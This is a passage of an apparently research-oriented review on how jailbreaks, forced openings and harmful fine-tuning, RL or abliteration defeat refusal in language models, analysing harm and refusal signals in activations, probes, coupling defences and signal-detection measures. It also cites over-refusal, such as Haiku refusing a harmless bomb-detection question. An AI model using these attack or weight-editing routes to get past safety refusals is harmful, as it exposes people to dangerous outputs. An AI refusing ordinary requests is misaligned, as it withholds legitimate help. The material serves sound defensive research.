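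The pressure to continue the text can also favour refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, the researchers asked Haiku a harmless question, how to detect a bomb, with the word "bomb" spelled out letter by letter. Haiku refused, and wrote that it does not give advice about creating weapons, although nobody had asked for that. Features for "bomb" and for refusing had together led it to name something that it would refuse. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence mentioned bomb detection instead. Like the base models that continued a forced apology, Haiku had begun a refusal and completed it. The pressure to continue therefore favours compliance or refusal depending on what the reply already contains.

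One test in Haiku suggests that a new sentence does more than give an unchanged harm signal a chance to take effect. The team switched off the features that mark the start of a new sentence. Haiku refused even more directly when they held its attention patterns fixed, but it kept complying when they let those patterns change in response. Refusal therefore depends on how the new sentence changes what Haiku attends to. Possibly, more information about harm reaches the next word at a sentence break than in mid-sentence. The harm signal would then have less weight within a sentence, and down-weighting would account for some of the delay. The method copies attention patterns from Haiku without explaining them, so it can't show whether this is right. The team also reports that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they expect other jailbreaks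 to work in other ways.

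## The view that the harm signal is damaged after all

Override and down-weighting both require the harm signal to survive the attack. A prefill leaves activations on the prompt unchanged, so the signal there survives. An attack that modifies the prompt can change those activations, and several studies have found that such attacks lower the harm reading. A weaker signal could explain compliance by itself. In the illustrative model, lowering the harm signal h from 0.95 to 0.3 cuts refusal from 99 to 35 percent, even with the signal's weight unchanged and no added push towards compliance.

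The assumption could also be true but irrelevant. An attack might leave one harm reading intact while damaging what the model actually uses to decide whether to refuse.

### Lower harm readings at the end of the instruction

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested this with 352 harmful requests and 25 kinds of jailbreak on four open chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. A later version (2026) adds another jailbreak and three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

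The team had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words and sentence structure. As the harmfulness direction, they used the difference between the mean activations for the harmful and harmless requests at the token that marks the end of the instruction. In successful attacks, the jailbreak text clearly lowered the cosine similarity between the activations and this direction in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and smallest in MPT 7B.

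The attacks that lowered this reading most did not succeed most often, although they should have if attacks worked by lowering it. A poem-based attack lowered the reading by one of the largest amounts, yet it worked on only a third of the requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, an attack that casts the model as an evil persona lowered the reading comparatively little and worked on over 96 percent. This is weak evidence against damage, because attacks of different kinds differ in many other ways. Comparing requests that a model answered and refused under the same attack would be a better test, but the team took these readings only from successful attacks. The team suggests that a model may recognise the harm without triggering a refusal, or that its tendency to follow instructions may dominate, which would be override.

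For each kind of jailbreak, they also averaged the change it causes in the model's activations, then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model processed other kinds. This stopped nearly all the attacks in most models. In every model except MPT 7B, the vectors pointed partly against the harmfulness direction, so the team removed that part and repeated the subtraction. The table shows the percentage of previously successful attacks that still worked.

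| Model | Full jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 58 | 80 |

The published results without the harmfulness part have the same average and standard deviation for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, even though the two models had different numbers of test cases. One of the two results is probably a copying error.

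The harmfulness part matters in every model in the table except MPT 7B. But subtracting a vector that points against harmfulness adds to the harm signal, which should restore refusal even if the attacks had overridden the signal rather than lowered it. The experiment therefore does not show that the attacks succeeded by lowering the signal.

The direction may also represent refusal, since it comes from the end-of-instruction tag. Ball and colleagues checked the direction by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse, but a refusal direction would have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues criticise studies of this kind, arguing that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at the end of the prompt simply because the model accepts both. When Ball and colleagues took the direction from all tokens of the instruction instead, the reductions were smaller in every model but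 MPT 7B. One would expect smaller reductions if part of the original reduction was a loss of refusal.

Cosine similarity can also fall without any loss of harm signal, because it depends on the overall length of the activations. It would make the earlier normalisation example, which was a case of down-weighting, look like damage.

### Attacks that reword the request

Zhao and colleagues also measured harmfulness under attack, but at the last token of the instruction, where they had found harmfulness and refusal easier to separate. They averaged their clustering score s over all layers, and a positive average means that the prompt clusters with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of accepted prompts that had a positive average.

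| Model | Optimised suffix | Template | Persuasion | Harmful request without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 100 | 100 | 41.6 | 93.9 |
| Llama3 8B | 91.0 | 100 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 53.5 | 75.0 | 54.6 |

The suffix attacks almost always left the harm reading on the harmful side, as did the templates in both Llama models. These attacks mainly lowered the refusal reading. Persuasion, which rewords the request to be more convincing, put 25 to 58 percent of prompts on the harmless side.

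The last column weakens the premise that the harm signal stays intact, even without an attack. Nearly half of the harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted in plain form scored as harmless, so a failure to recognise harm may be enough to explain why it accepted these requests. The earlier finding that accepted harmful requests cluster with other harmful ones was based on averages, which can hide many exceptions. However, the exact percentages depend on using 0 as the boundary between harmful and harmless scores, and Zhao and colleagues say the right boundary may be elsewhere.

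A low score after persuasion could mean that the model misjudged the request, or that the new wording is less explicit. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, flagged at most 18 percent of the persuasion prompts, fewer than the models' own activations did. Much of the evidence of harm may therefore be missing from the words. Zhao and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some of the prompts counted as accepted may have received vague or harmless answers.

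In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues found that three kinds of attack changed the two readings differently. The table describes successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at a late layer. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

| Attack | Harm reading on the prompt | Refusal reading on the prompt | Both readings during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Remains active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Falls below zero | Remains active | Strong |
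| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Persona framing fits the premise that the harm signal stays intact, as do the roleplay measurements, in which the contrast at the request mostly remained. Rewording fits the view that the signal is damaged, as do the persuasion results. Whether the signal is damaged seems to depend on whether an attack changes the words of the request or only the text around them, although the Qwen2 template result does not fit this pattern.

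Under the rewording attack, the model complied even though the refusal reading was active. Lower harm readings therefore can't fully explain the compliance, unless the refusal direction was picking up something that does not produce a refusal.

Readings taken during the reply suggest that damage to the harm signal on the prompt can be temporary. Chua and colleagues derived a harm direction for replies by averaging activations over the first 32 reply tokens and contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the model's refusal direction. On this measure, replies to the reworded prompts looked as harmful as replies to plain harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly recognised the bomb request only after restating it. If the signal returns while the model keeps complying, damage explains why the model started to comply but not why it continued.

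The recovery may look stronger than it is. A direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones may respond to harmful words the model has already written, whether or not the model uses that information. Chua and colleagues also measured the signal for each kind of attack at the token where it peaked. The refusal reading also rose during the reply, but it did not stop the model. Chua and colleagues suggest that it rises too late to change a reply the model has already begun.

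### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions on harmful prompts, which they call coupling. For each harmful prompt, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = max(0, m − c_harm) + max(0, m − c_refusal)

Here c_harm is the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the request's last token, c_refusal is the similarity with the refusal direction at the last template token, and m is a target value. The loss reaches 0 only when both similarities are at least m. On harmless prompts, training instead penalises any positive similarity. A matching loss applies to the reply. The method also trains the model directly on refusal text, and another term keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

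The table compares coupling with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first four rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of alarming-sounding but harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, coupling | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen, coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
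| Rewording | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Code | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

Coupling works well as a defence. In Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced the success rate of the first three attacks to under 1 percent and of the code attack from 68.8 to 24.2 percent.

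The coupling result is much weaker evidence about why the original models comply. Ordinary fine-tuning was about as effective against rewording, without treating the two directions specially. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost two thirds of coupling's average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the code attack. Yet Chua and colleagues report that activations for this attack stayed close to those for harmless prompts even after training, because there was hardly any signal for the coupling loss to strengthen. Coupled signals are therefore unlikely to explain that part of the advantage. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the loss term that protects behaviour on harmless prompts, which may explain some of the difference in mistaken refusals.

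The loss also does not require harmfulness to cause refusal, because training can satisfy it by strengthening each direction separately. Training could therefore succeed whether the harm signal in the original model was weak, had little weight or was overridden by a stronger push to comply. The code attack is more informative, because its low harm reading and the small effect of coupling on its activations are what one would expect if the model hardly recognises the request as harmful before it answers.

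### When a probe finds less harm

An attack that rewords a request could lower its probe score without damaging the harm signal, just by making it less like the probe's training data. Even with no attack involved, Kwon's probe scored differently worded unsafe requests from XSTest about half as high as AdvBench requests.

The probe still separated XSTest's unsafe requests from its alarming but harmless ones with an AUC of 0.79, so it picked up some information about harm. Kwon tried to fix the low scores by training a new probe on harmful requests from more than one source. The new probe detected more unsafe requests but also flagged 64 percent of the harmless prompts, up from 12 percent. The scores alone can't show whether Qwen2.5-1.5B represents the XSTest requests as less harmful or represents their harm in a way the probe doesn't detect.

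A probe can also read the wrong part of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on 900 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The probes read the last prompt token and had been trained on plain harmful and benign prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged as harmful. The last two columns are for a second detector, which reads the activations across the user's whole text.

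| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Harmful in template, last token | Harmless XSTest, last token | Harmful in template, whole text | Harmless XSTest, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

Across the three models, the last-token probes missed 696 prompts. In 279 of these, Doda could find the original request word for word inside the template, and in every one the probe flagged harm somewhere in the request. The highest score there averaged at least 0.95, against at most 0.17 at the last token. Doda concludes that evidence of harm is present at the request but that the probe can no longer detect it by the end of the prompt.

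The high scores at the request are less convincing than they look, because the probe also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt when Doda took the highest score from anywhere in the prompt. In Llama, those harmless prompts averaged 0.998, the same average as the missed harmful requests had at their own tokens. A probe trained only on last tokens may give unreliable scores at other tokens.

The whole-text detector compares a prompt's sequence of activations with typical sequences from plain harmful and plain benign prompts, so it doesn't rely on one high score. It caught 652 of the 696 prompts that the last-token probes had missed, which makes it more likely that information about harm survives somewhere in the text. But Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the detector may have responded to the templates. This concern is realistic because roleplay text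 alone triggered Zhang and colleagues' toxic-concept detector in two models.

Kwon cites Doda's results as evidence that prompt-modifying attacks weaken or displace the harm representation, but a fixed probe cannot distinguish weakening from displacement. Doda compared the average last-token activations of jailbreak prompts that the probe missed with those of benign prompts. Only 2.4 to 3.5 percent of the squared length of this difference lay in the part of activation space that the probe reads. The two groups therefore differed mostly in ways that the probe could not detect, though some of the difference may come from the jailbreak templates. Larger versions of the probe did not reliably find more jailbreaks, but they were trained on the same plain prompts. A new probe trained on harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak templates would better test whether the harm information was gone.

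### What "intact" should mean

Anyone who calls a harm signal intact should say which property they measured, at which position, compared with what, and how they know that the model uses it.

The probe should measure harmfulness rather than refusal, a dataset's phrasing or the style of a jailbreak. Testing it on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses can separate harmfulness from refusal. Testing it on requests from sources outside the probe's training data can show how much its score depends on wording. Kwon's prefill result, for example, concerns AdvBench-style harm, possibly mixed with refusal.

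The position of a harm signal has to include both the token and the layer. The signal can be strong at the request and weak at the start of the reply, or return only after the model has begun to answer. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the directions for recognising harm and for refusing were strongly opposed in early layers and about as similar as random directions in deep layers.

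The comparison needs the same request without the attack, and a harmless request both with and without it. One simple measure is the share of the original contrast that remains:

share remaining = (harmful with attack − harmless with attack) / (harmful plain − harmless plain)

Suppose harmful requests normally score 0.95 for harm and harmless ones 0.05, a gap of 0.90, and a harmful request scores 0.60 under attack. If a harmless request in the same attack text scores 0.05, the gap is 0.55, or 61 percent of normal. If the harmless request scores 0.55, the gap is only 6 percent of normal, and the score of 0.60 mostly reflects the attack text. A prefill comes after the prompt and cannot change the gap there, so the comparison has to use positions in the reply.

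To show that the model uses the signal, researchers have to change it at the stated position and check whether refusal changes. Zhao and colleagues' steering results for Llama2 and Qwen2 suggest that a signal can be available for judging a request but contribute little to refusing it. Researchers also have to make this change during the attack, because a signal that makes the model refuse plain requests may stop doing so once the attack is present.

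## Whether harm still affects the decision under attack

If an attack overrides the harm signal, the model should remain as sensitive to harm as usual but have a higher refusal threshold, whereas down-weighting should make it less sensitive. Kwon argues for override, writing that "the strong attack overrides the harm signal rather than the model down-weighting it".

The evidence for that sentence comes from a milder attack. Under the agreeable opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused too few requests to show whether harm influenced its refusals. Kwon therefore used a noncommittal opening, which acknowledges the request without agreeing to it. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. The harm score at layer 12 predicted which requests it refused with an AUC of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one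 63 percent of the time. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.72.

Kwon also checked two simpler explanations, the length of the request and the number of alarming words in it. Both predicted the outcome hardly better than guessing (0.50 to 0.54), and adjusting for them left the harm score's AUC at 0.73. Kwon calls the evidence moderate because there were only 70 requests, and the refused and answered ones may also differ in topic, severity or formality.

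The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error (SE) for an AUC of A, with m refused and n answered requests:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m·n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

With A = 0.63, m = 41 and n = 29, the standard error is 0.067 and the 95 percent interval is about 0.50 to 0.76, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing, if at all. The interval for 0.72 is about 0.60 to 0.84, but this overstates the evidence because Kwon picked the layer with the highest value. Under the agreeable opening, with 3 refusals in 100, an AUC of 0.63 would have an interval from about 0.3 to almost 1.

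### What the milder opening leaves open

Kwon's result shows at most that harm kept some influence under the milder opening. It does not exclude partial down-weighting, because the AUC depends on how much the requests differ in harm as well as on how strongly harm affects the decision. Suppose the harm signals of refused and answered requests follow two normal curves with the same standard deviation. In the illustrative model, the AUC would be 0.63 if the weight w were still 8 and the standard deviation were 0.06, but also if w had fallen to 3.8 and the standard deviation were 0.12. For the same reason, the low AUC isn't evidence of down-weighting. Kwon's harmful requests come from AdvBench, and if they barely differ in harm, even a model fully sensitive to harm would produce a low AUC.

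Kwon also has no slope without an attack to compare against, because Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses practically every AdvBench request. SmolLM2 is more promising for this comparison, because it refused 63 percent of harmful requests without an attack and 27 of 50 under a mild opening chosen for it. But Kwon used SmolLM2's mix of refusals and compliance to look for a direction that separates the two, and the AUCs for harm strength come from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The mild opening also barely reduced SmolLM2's refusals, so there may have been little override or down-weighting to detect.

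The milder opening also uses different wording, so it can't be treated as a weaker version of the same attack. People often acknowledge a request before turning it down, so a refusal follows much more naturally from the noncommittal opening than from an agreeable one. Harm could therefore still affect whether the model refuses after the mild opening but have no influence after the strong one, where the model may merely be continuing the text.

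Keeping the agreeable opening but reducing the reply's attention to it could approximate a weaker attack. With Kwon's early attention cut, the model refused 24 percent of requests, enough for a rough test of whether those requests had higher harm scores than the rest. The cut could also change the model's sensitivity, so the test would still not be clean.

Kwon is more cautious about down-weighting elsewhere in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. One experiment tests where in the reply adding harm signal restores refusal, and Kwon says it cannot distinguish active down-weighting of the signal from passive continuation. A later comparison with base models led Kwon to favour passive continuation, but that comparison provides no evidence about harm sensitivity.

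Harm was also not the main difference between the two groups under the mild opening. A probe that Kwon trained to predict the outcome from all the activations at one layer reached an AUC of about 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the harm direction. The 0.85 is imprecise because there were only 70 requests, but the gap suggests that much of what decided the outcome lay outside the harm direction. Override could produce this gap if the opening affected some requests more than others. Down-weighting could also produce it, because other influences would then matter relatively more.

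### Separating sensitivity from willingness to refuse

Signal detection theory is a method from psychology for separating how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of thing from how readily the observer reports one of them. Applied to refusal, it uses the hit rate H, which is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

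d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The discriminability d′ is 0 if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion c measures reluctance to refuse, and is negative for a model that refuses often and positive for one that seldom refuses.

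The table applies the formulas to the weak attacks in the illustrative model, using h = 0.95 for harmful requests and h = 0.1 for harmless ones. It also includes a damaged signal case, where the attack lowers h for harmful requests to 0.45 and changes nothing else.

| Condition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99% | 10% | 3.6 | −0.5 | 6.8 |
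| Weak override | 65% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Partial down-weighting | 65% | 7% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Damaged signal | 65% | 10% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The three attacks leave the same share of harmful requests refused, but d′ falls from 3.6 to about 3.3 under override and to 1.9 under down-weighting. The small drop under override is an artefact. The formula for d′ assumes a normal curve, while the illustrative model uses a logistic one, whose tails are longer. The difference in log-odds avoids this problem and stays at 6.8, because the push to comply lowers both log-odds equally and cancels out:

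difference in log-odds = w · (h of harmful requests − h of harmless requests)

Down-weighting reduces w and a damaged signal reduces the difference in h, so the two look very similar in the table. Researchers who find a lower d′ would still have to measure the harm signal separately to tell them apart.

Very strong attacks make d′ misleading. Under the strong override in the illustrative model, d′ drops to 2.1 although the weight of harm has not changed. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the model would probably refuse about 3 of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. After the usual adjustment for rates of 0, d′ would be only 0.8. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for severe down-weighting.

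Kwon's paper has a similar figure: using Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals under the agreeable opening to detect harmful requests gives an AUC of 0.51, close to chance. For a yes-or-no response, the AUC equals (1 + H − FA)/2, where H and FA are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused, so it must be close to 0.5 whenever a model refuses almost nothing. The 0.51 therefore doesn't count against Kwon's claim of override.

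### System prompts and the criterion

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth measured d′ and c for refusal while changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each of which set a priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The prompts stated the priority at three levels of detail.

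They tested ten open-weight models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest. Across the 13 models, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini. Gemini's value is uncertain because it was tested on so few requests.

The system prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering. Every model was more inclined to refuse with the prompts that prioritised refusing. After allowing for the other factors, the prompt family accounted for 29 percent of the remaining variation in c and 8 percent of that in d′. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern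 when they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

A change in willingness to refuse can therefore leave discrimination almost intact, as override predicts. But the system prompts were mild. The most permissive ones told models to answer safe requests without hesitation, and none told them to help with harmful ones. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, the change in c from 0.30 to 0.55 would reduce refusals of unsafe requests from about 82 to 74 percent. The weak override in the table moves c by about 1.7, nearly seven times as far. An attack that strong may also affect sensitivity in ways that a mild instruction does not.

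Labelling errors may also have distorted d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only plain refusals as refusals, so they grouped replies that asked for clarification or offered a safe alternative with harmful answers. About a third of replies asked for clarification. A small model labelled the replies, and one human rater agreed with its labels on 72 of 105 replies from the three proprietary models. The two agreed on most refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 replies that the rater classed as safe help.

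The analysis assumes that pressure towards one answer changes the criterion but not the sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption for language models' judgments of texts and found that it held approximately. The override and down-weighting explanations differ on whether it also holds for jailbreaks.

Nobody appears to have published d′ and c for the same model with and without a jailbreak. Gupta and Tanwisuth cite two earlier uses of signal detection theory with language models, one on factual questions at different sampling temperatures and one on models' predictions of their own refusals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* may have the closest result for jailbreaks. Requests that models still refused kept more of the contrast between harmful and benign, though that contrast could partly reflect the refusal itself.

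### Testing with graded evidence

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe only two points on the refusal curve. Dong and colleagues measured more of the curve in their experiment on using tools. They gave each situation a position v on a scale where 0 is the goal, and calculated how much closer a tool would bring it to the goal:

evidence = |v| − |v + change made by the tool|

A very dry room has v = −2, and a humidifier adds 2, so the evidence for using it is 2 − 0 = 2. In a dangerously wet room, with v = 3, the same humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2. The questions thus require the same knowledge about humidifiers, and only the state of the room changes the right answer. Dong and colleagues then fitted this curve to each model's answers:

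log-odds of "yes" = slope · (evidence − crossing point)

The curve's slope measures the model's sensitivity to the evidence, and its crossing point is the level of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time. To study refusal, researchers could replace the evidence with graded levels of harm and fit the curve with and without an attack to see whether the attack lowers the slope.

Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, and the results show what a finding of override might look like.

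| Model | Slope before | Slope after | Crossing point before | Crossing point after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 3.47 | 0.19 |

None of the slopes changed significantly, but some may still have changed. Mistral's fell by 0.17, more than a quarter, but the error on that change was 0.10, so the fall may be due to chance. Dong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the slopes were equal to within 0.12. Even with 940 questions, they could confirm this only for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, not for the other two models. Showing that an attack leaves harm sensitivity unchanged requires the same kind of test, and Kwon's 70 requests are far too few for one.

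Dong and colleagues also found that an apparent threshold for acting can be a preference for a particular word. They reversed some questions, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the reluctance to act was almost entirely a preference for answering "no". An agreeable opening could similarly make a model favour words of agreement without making it more willing to help. Asking the model under attack to judge the request, with agreement meaning that it should refuse, could help separate a preference for agreeing from a willingness to help.

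The slope also depends on the scale of a model's log-odds, which can differ between versions of the same model. In *Represented but misread*, the log-odds for texts of the same class had standard deviations of 0.61 to 2.89 in models with further training and 0.21 to 0.53 in base models. If an attack shrank all of a model's log-odds toward zero, the slope for harm would fall even though harm kept its weight relative to everything else. Researchers could check for this by measuring how much the log-odds vary between requests of equal harm.

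### Finding requests that are neither always nor never refused

Applying this method to refusal needs a set of requests that vary in harm. Tanay Gondil's five-level set, from *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, is a natural candidate. It ranges from safe educational questions at level 1 to AdvBench requests at level 5, with ten borderline requests per topic at level 3 and five per topic at every other level. Gondil used it to study how well Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B predict their own refusals, so the paper's d′ and c values describe self-prediction, not how well the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

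The models' refusal rate rose unevenly across the levels. It jumped from 0.3 percent at level 3 to 57 percent at level 4, an increase of about 6 in log-odds. Only level 4 had a rate clearly away from both 0 and 100 percent. An attack that lowered the log-odds by 4 would reduce refusal there to about 2 percent, leaving hardly any refusals to compare. The set would need many more requests between levels 3 and 4, and others between levels 4 and 5.

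Gondil concludes that models are rarely undecided, because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent. That number is low largely because each request had three wordings, so its refusal rate could normally be only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The number of requests with mixed results across wordings is more informative. It was only 18 to 75 out of 300, depending on the model, which suggests fairly sharp transitions. These would make it hard to measure a slope for individual requests.

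Some models refuse too few harmful requests, even without an attack, for a test that compares refusal rates across levels of severity. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-3, an open model, refused 0, 17, 0 and 17 percent of requests with harmful intent at four levels of severity. An attack could therefore remove all of OLMo-3's sensitivity to severity and hardly change its refusal rates.

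A small set in Kwon's paper avoids both extremes. It has 24 requests that could serve a good or bad purpose, such as getting into a locked phone, each in three versions. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 33 percent when the user gave an innocent reason, 62 percent with no reason and 71 percent with a harmful one. With the agreeable opening, it refused none of the requests without a reason, so that attack is again too strong for measuring a slope. A milder attack might leave some refusals in all three versions, which would allow a comparison with the topic of each request held constant.

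The current set of 24 requests is probably too small to detect even a halving of the model's sensitivity to the user's purpose under attack. Without an attack, the log-odds of refusal differ by about 1.6 between innocent and harmful reasons, with a rough 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 2.8.

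## Fine-tuned models and models that reason before answering

The attacks discussed so far don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns one set of activations into the next. (The weight w in the illustrative equation summarises what these numbers jointly do with the harm signal and is not itself one of them.) A jailbreak prompt or a forced opening can change the harm signal's influence only while its text is present, but further training could change that influence permanently.

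### What harmful fine-tuning leaves in place

Zhao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests damages its harm signal. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of such compliance, then measured the signal at the last token of new harmful requests. The models now complied with these requests, but the signal hardly changed, even after training on 400 examples.

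An internal signal that could cause refusal also survived fine-tuning. The team compared activations at the end of the prompt for harmless requests and for harmful requests that the model had come to accept. Adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. The weakening could reflect partial down-weighting. It could also mean that the difference captured the refusal direction less accurately, since the team derived it from the fine-tuned model's own activations.

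The test steered along only this refusal direction, so it did not establish that the fine-tuned models still used the harm pattern. The pattern survived at the right position, but this meets only part of the standard for an intact representation.

### Three routes to an unsafe model

*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B unsafe: harmful supervised fine-tuning, harmful reinforcement learning, and abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress a refusal direction. The three methods produced similarly harmful answers. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the original Qwen model scored 1.04 on AdvBench, while its three unsafe versions scored between 4.59 and 4.98 on AdvBench and a second set of requests. The unsafe Llama versions scored about the same.

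The researchers then gave the models a self-audit, in which the model rated a request instead of answering it. The ratings covered how clearly the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. In another test, they reminded the model to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering. The table compares the results, with harmfulness scores before and after the reminder.

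| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | Collapses in both models | Close to the original in both | Weaker in Qwen, close to the original in Llama |
| Reminder, Qwen | 4.54 to 4.29 | 4.99 to 1.53 | Moderate fall |
| Reminder, Llama | 4.83 to 4.78 | 4.98 to 2.56 | Larger fall than in Qwen |
| Refusal reading kept | Much less than with reinforcement learning | The most of the three | Almost none |
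| Restoring the refusal reading | Almost no effect | Partly restores refusal | Largely restores refusal |

The models changed by reinforcement learning are the clearest case of recognising harm and complying anyway. They rated the requests about as harmful as the original models did, but answered them when asked directly. However, the two tests use different prompts, and the harm-rating audit explicitly tells the model not to answer. The audit shows that the model can still judge harm when asked to, but the harm signal may be weaker when the model is simply answering.

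The collapse after supervised fine-tuning seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings, and Kabir and Tiganj did not use a larger training set, which might have explained the difference. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues read activations, while the self-audit requires the model to understand a question and report a judgment. The fine-tuned models had also lost much of their general ability. On a school mathematics test, Qwen's score fell from 71.3 to 9.1 percent and Llama's from 84.6 to 0.7 percent. Models this impaired could fail an audit even with an intact harm representation, so the collapse is weak evidence that the harm signal was damaged.

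The last row of the table comes from an experiment that restored part of the original model's activations. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the activations extended along the original refusal direction v, in the original model (α_original) and in the unsafe one (α_unsafe). They then added some multiple λ of the difference:

h_new = h + λ · (α_original − α_unsafe) · v

With λ = 1, the unsafe model gets exactly the original refusal reading. This intervention largely repaired the abliterated models, as expected if the edit had mainly removed that reading. It had almost no effect after supervised fine-tuning, even at the best layer and strength. In the fine-tuned models, the refusal signal may have lost its influence, the tendency to comply may have become too strong for it to override, or training may have changed which direction produces refusal.

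The partial repair after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the amount added depends on how much of the original reading is missing. If an unsafe model had kept 80 percent of that reading, setting λ to 1 would add only the remaining 20 percent. Refusal might then recover only partly even if each added unit had its full effect. To compare sensitivity, the researchers would have to add equal amounts to the original and unsafe models.

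### Why changed weights do not prove down-weighting

Training could lower w, which would be a lasting form of down-weighting. It could instead lower b, the model's general readiness to refuse, without changing w. In the equation, lowering b has the same effect as raising the push to comply, so this would be a lasting form of override.

Kabir and Tiganj report near-total compliance, which cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, for the same reason that a very strong jailbreak cannot. Their description of the reinforcement-learning route as preserving the "safety geometry" while redirecting the model's behaviour also fits both.

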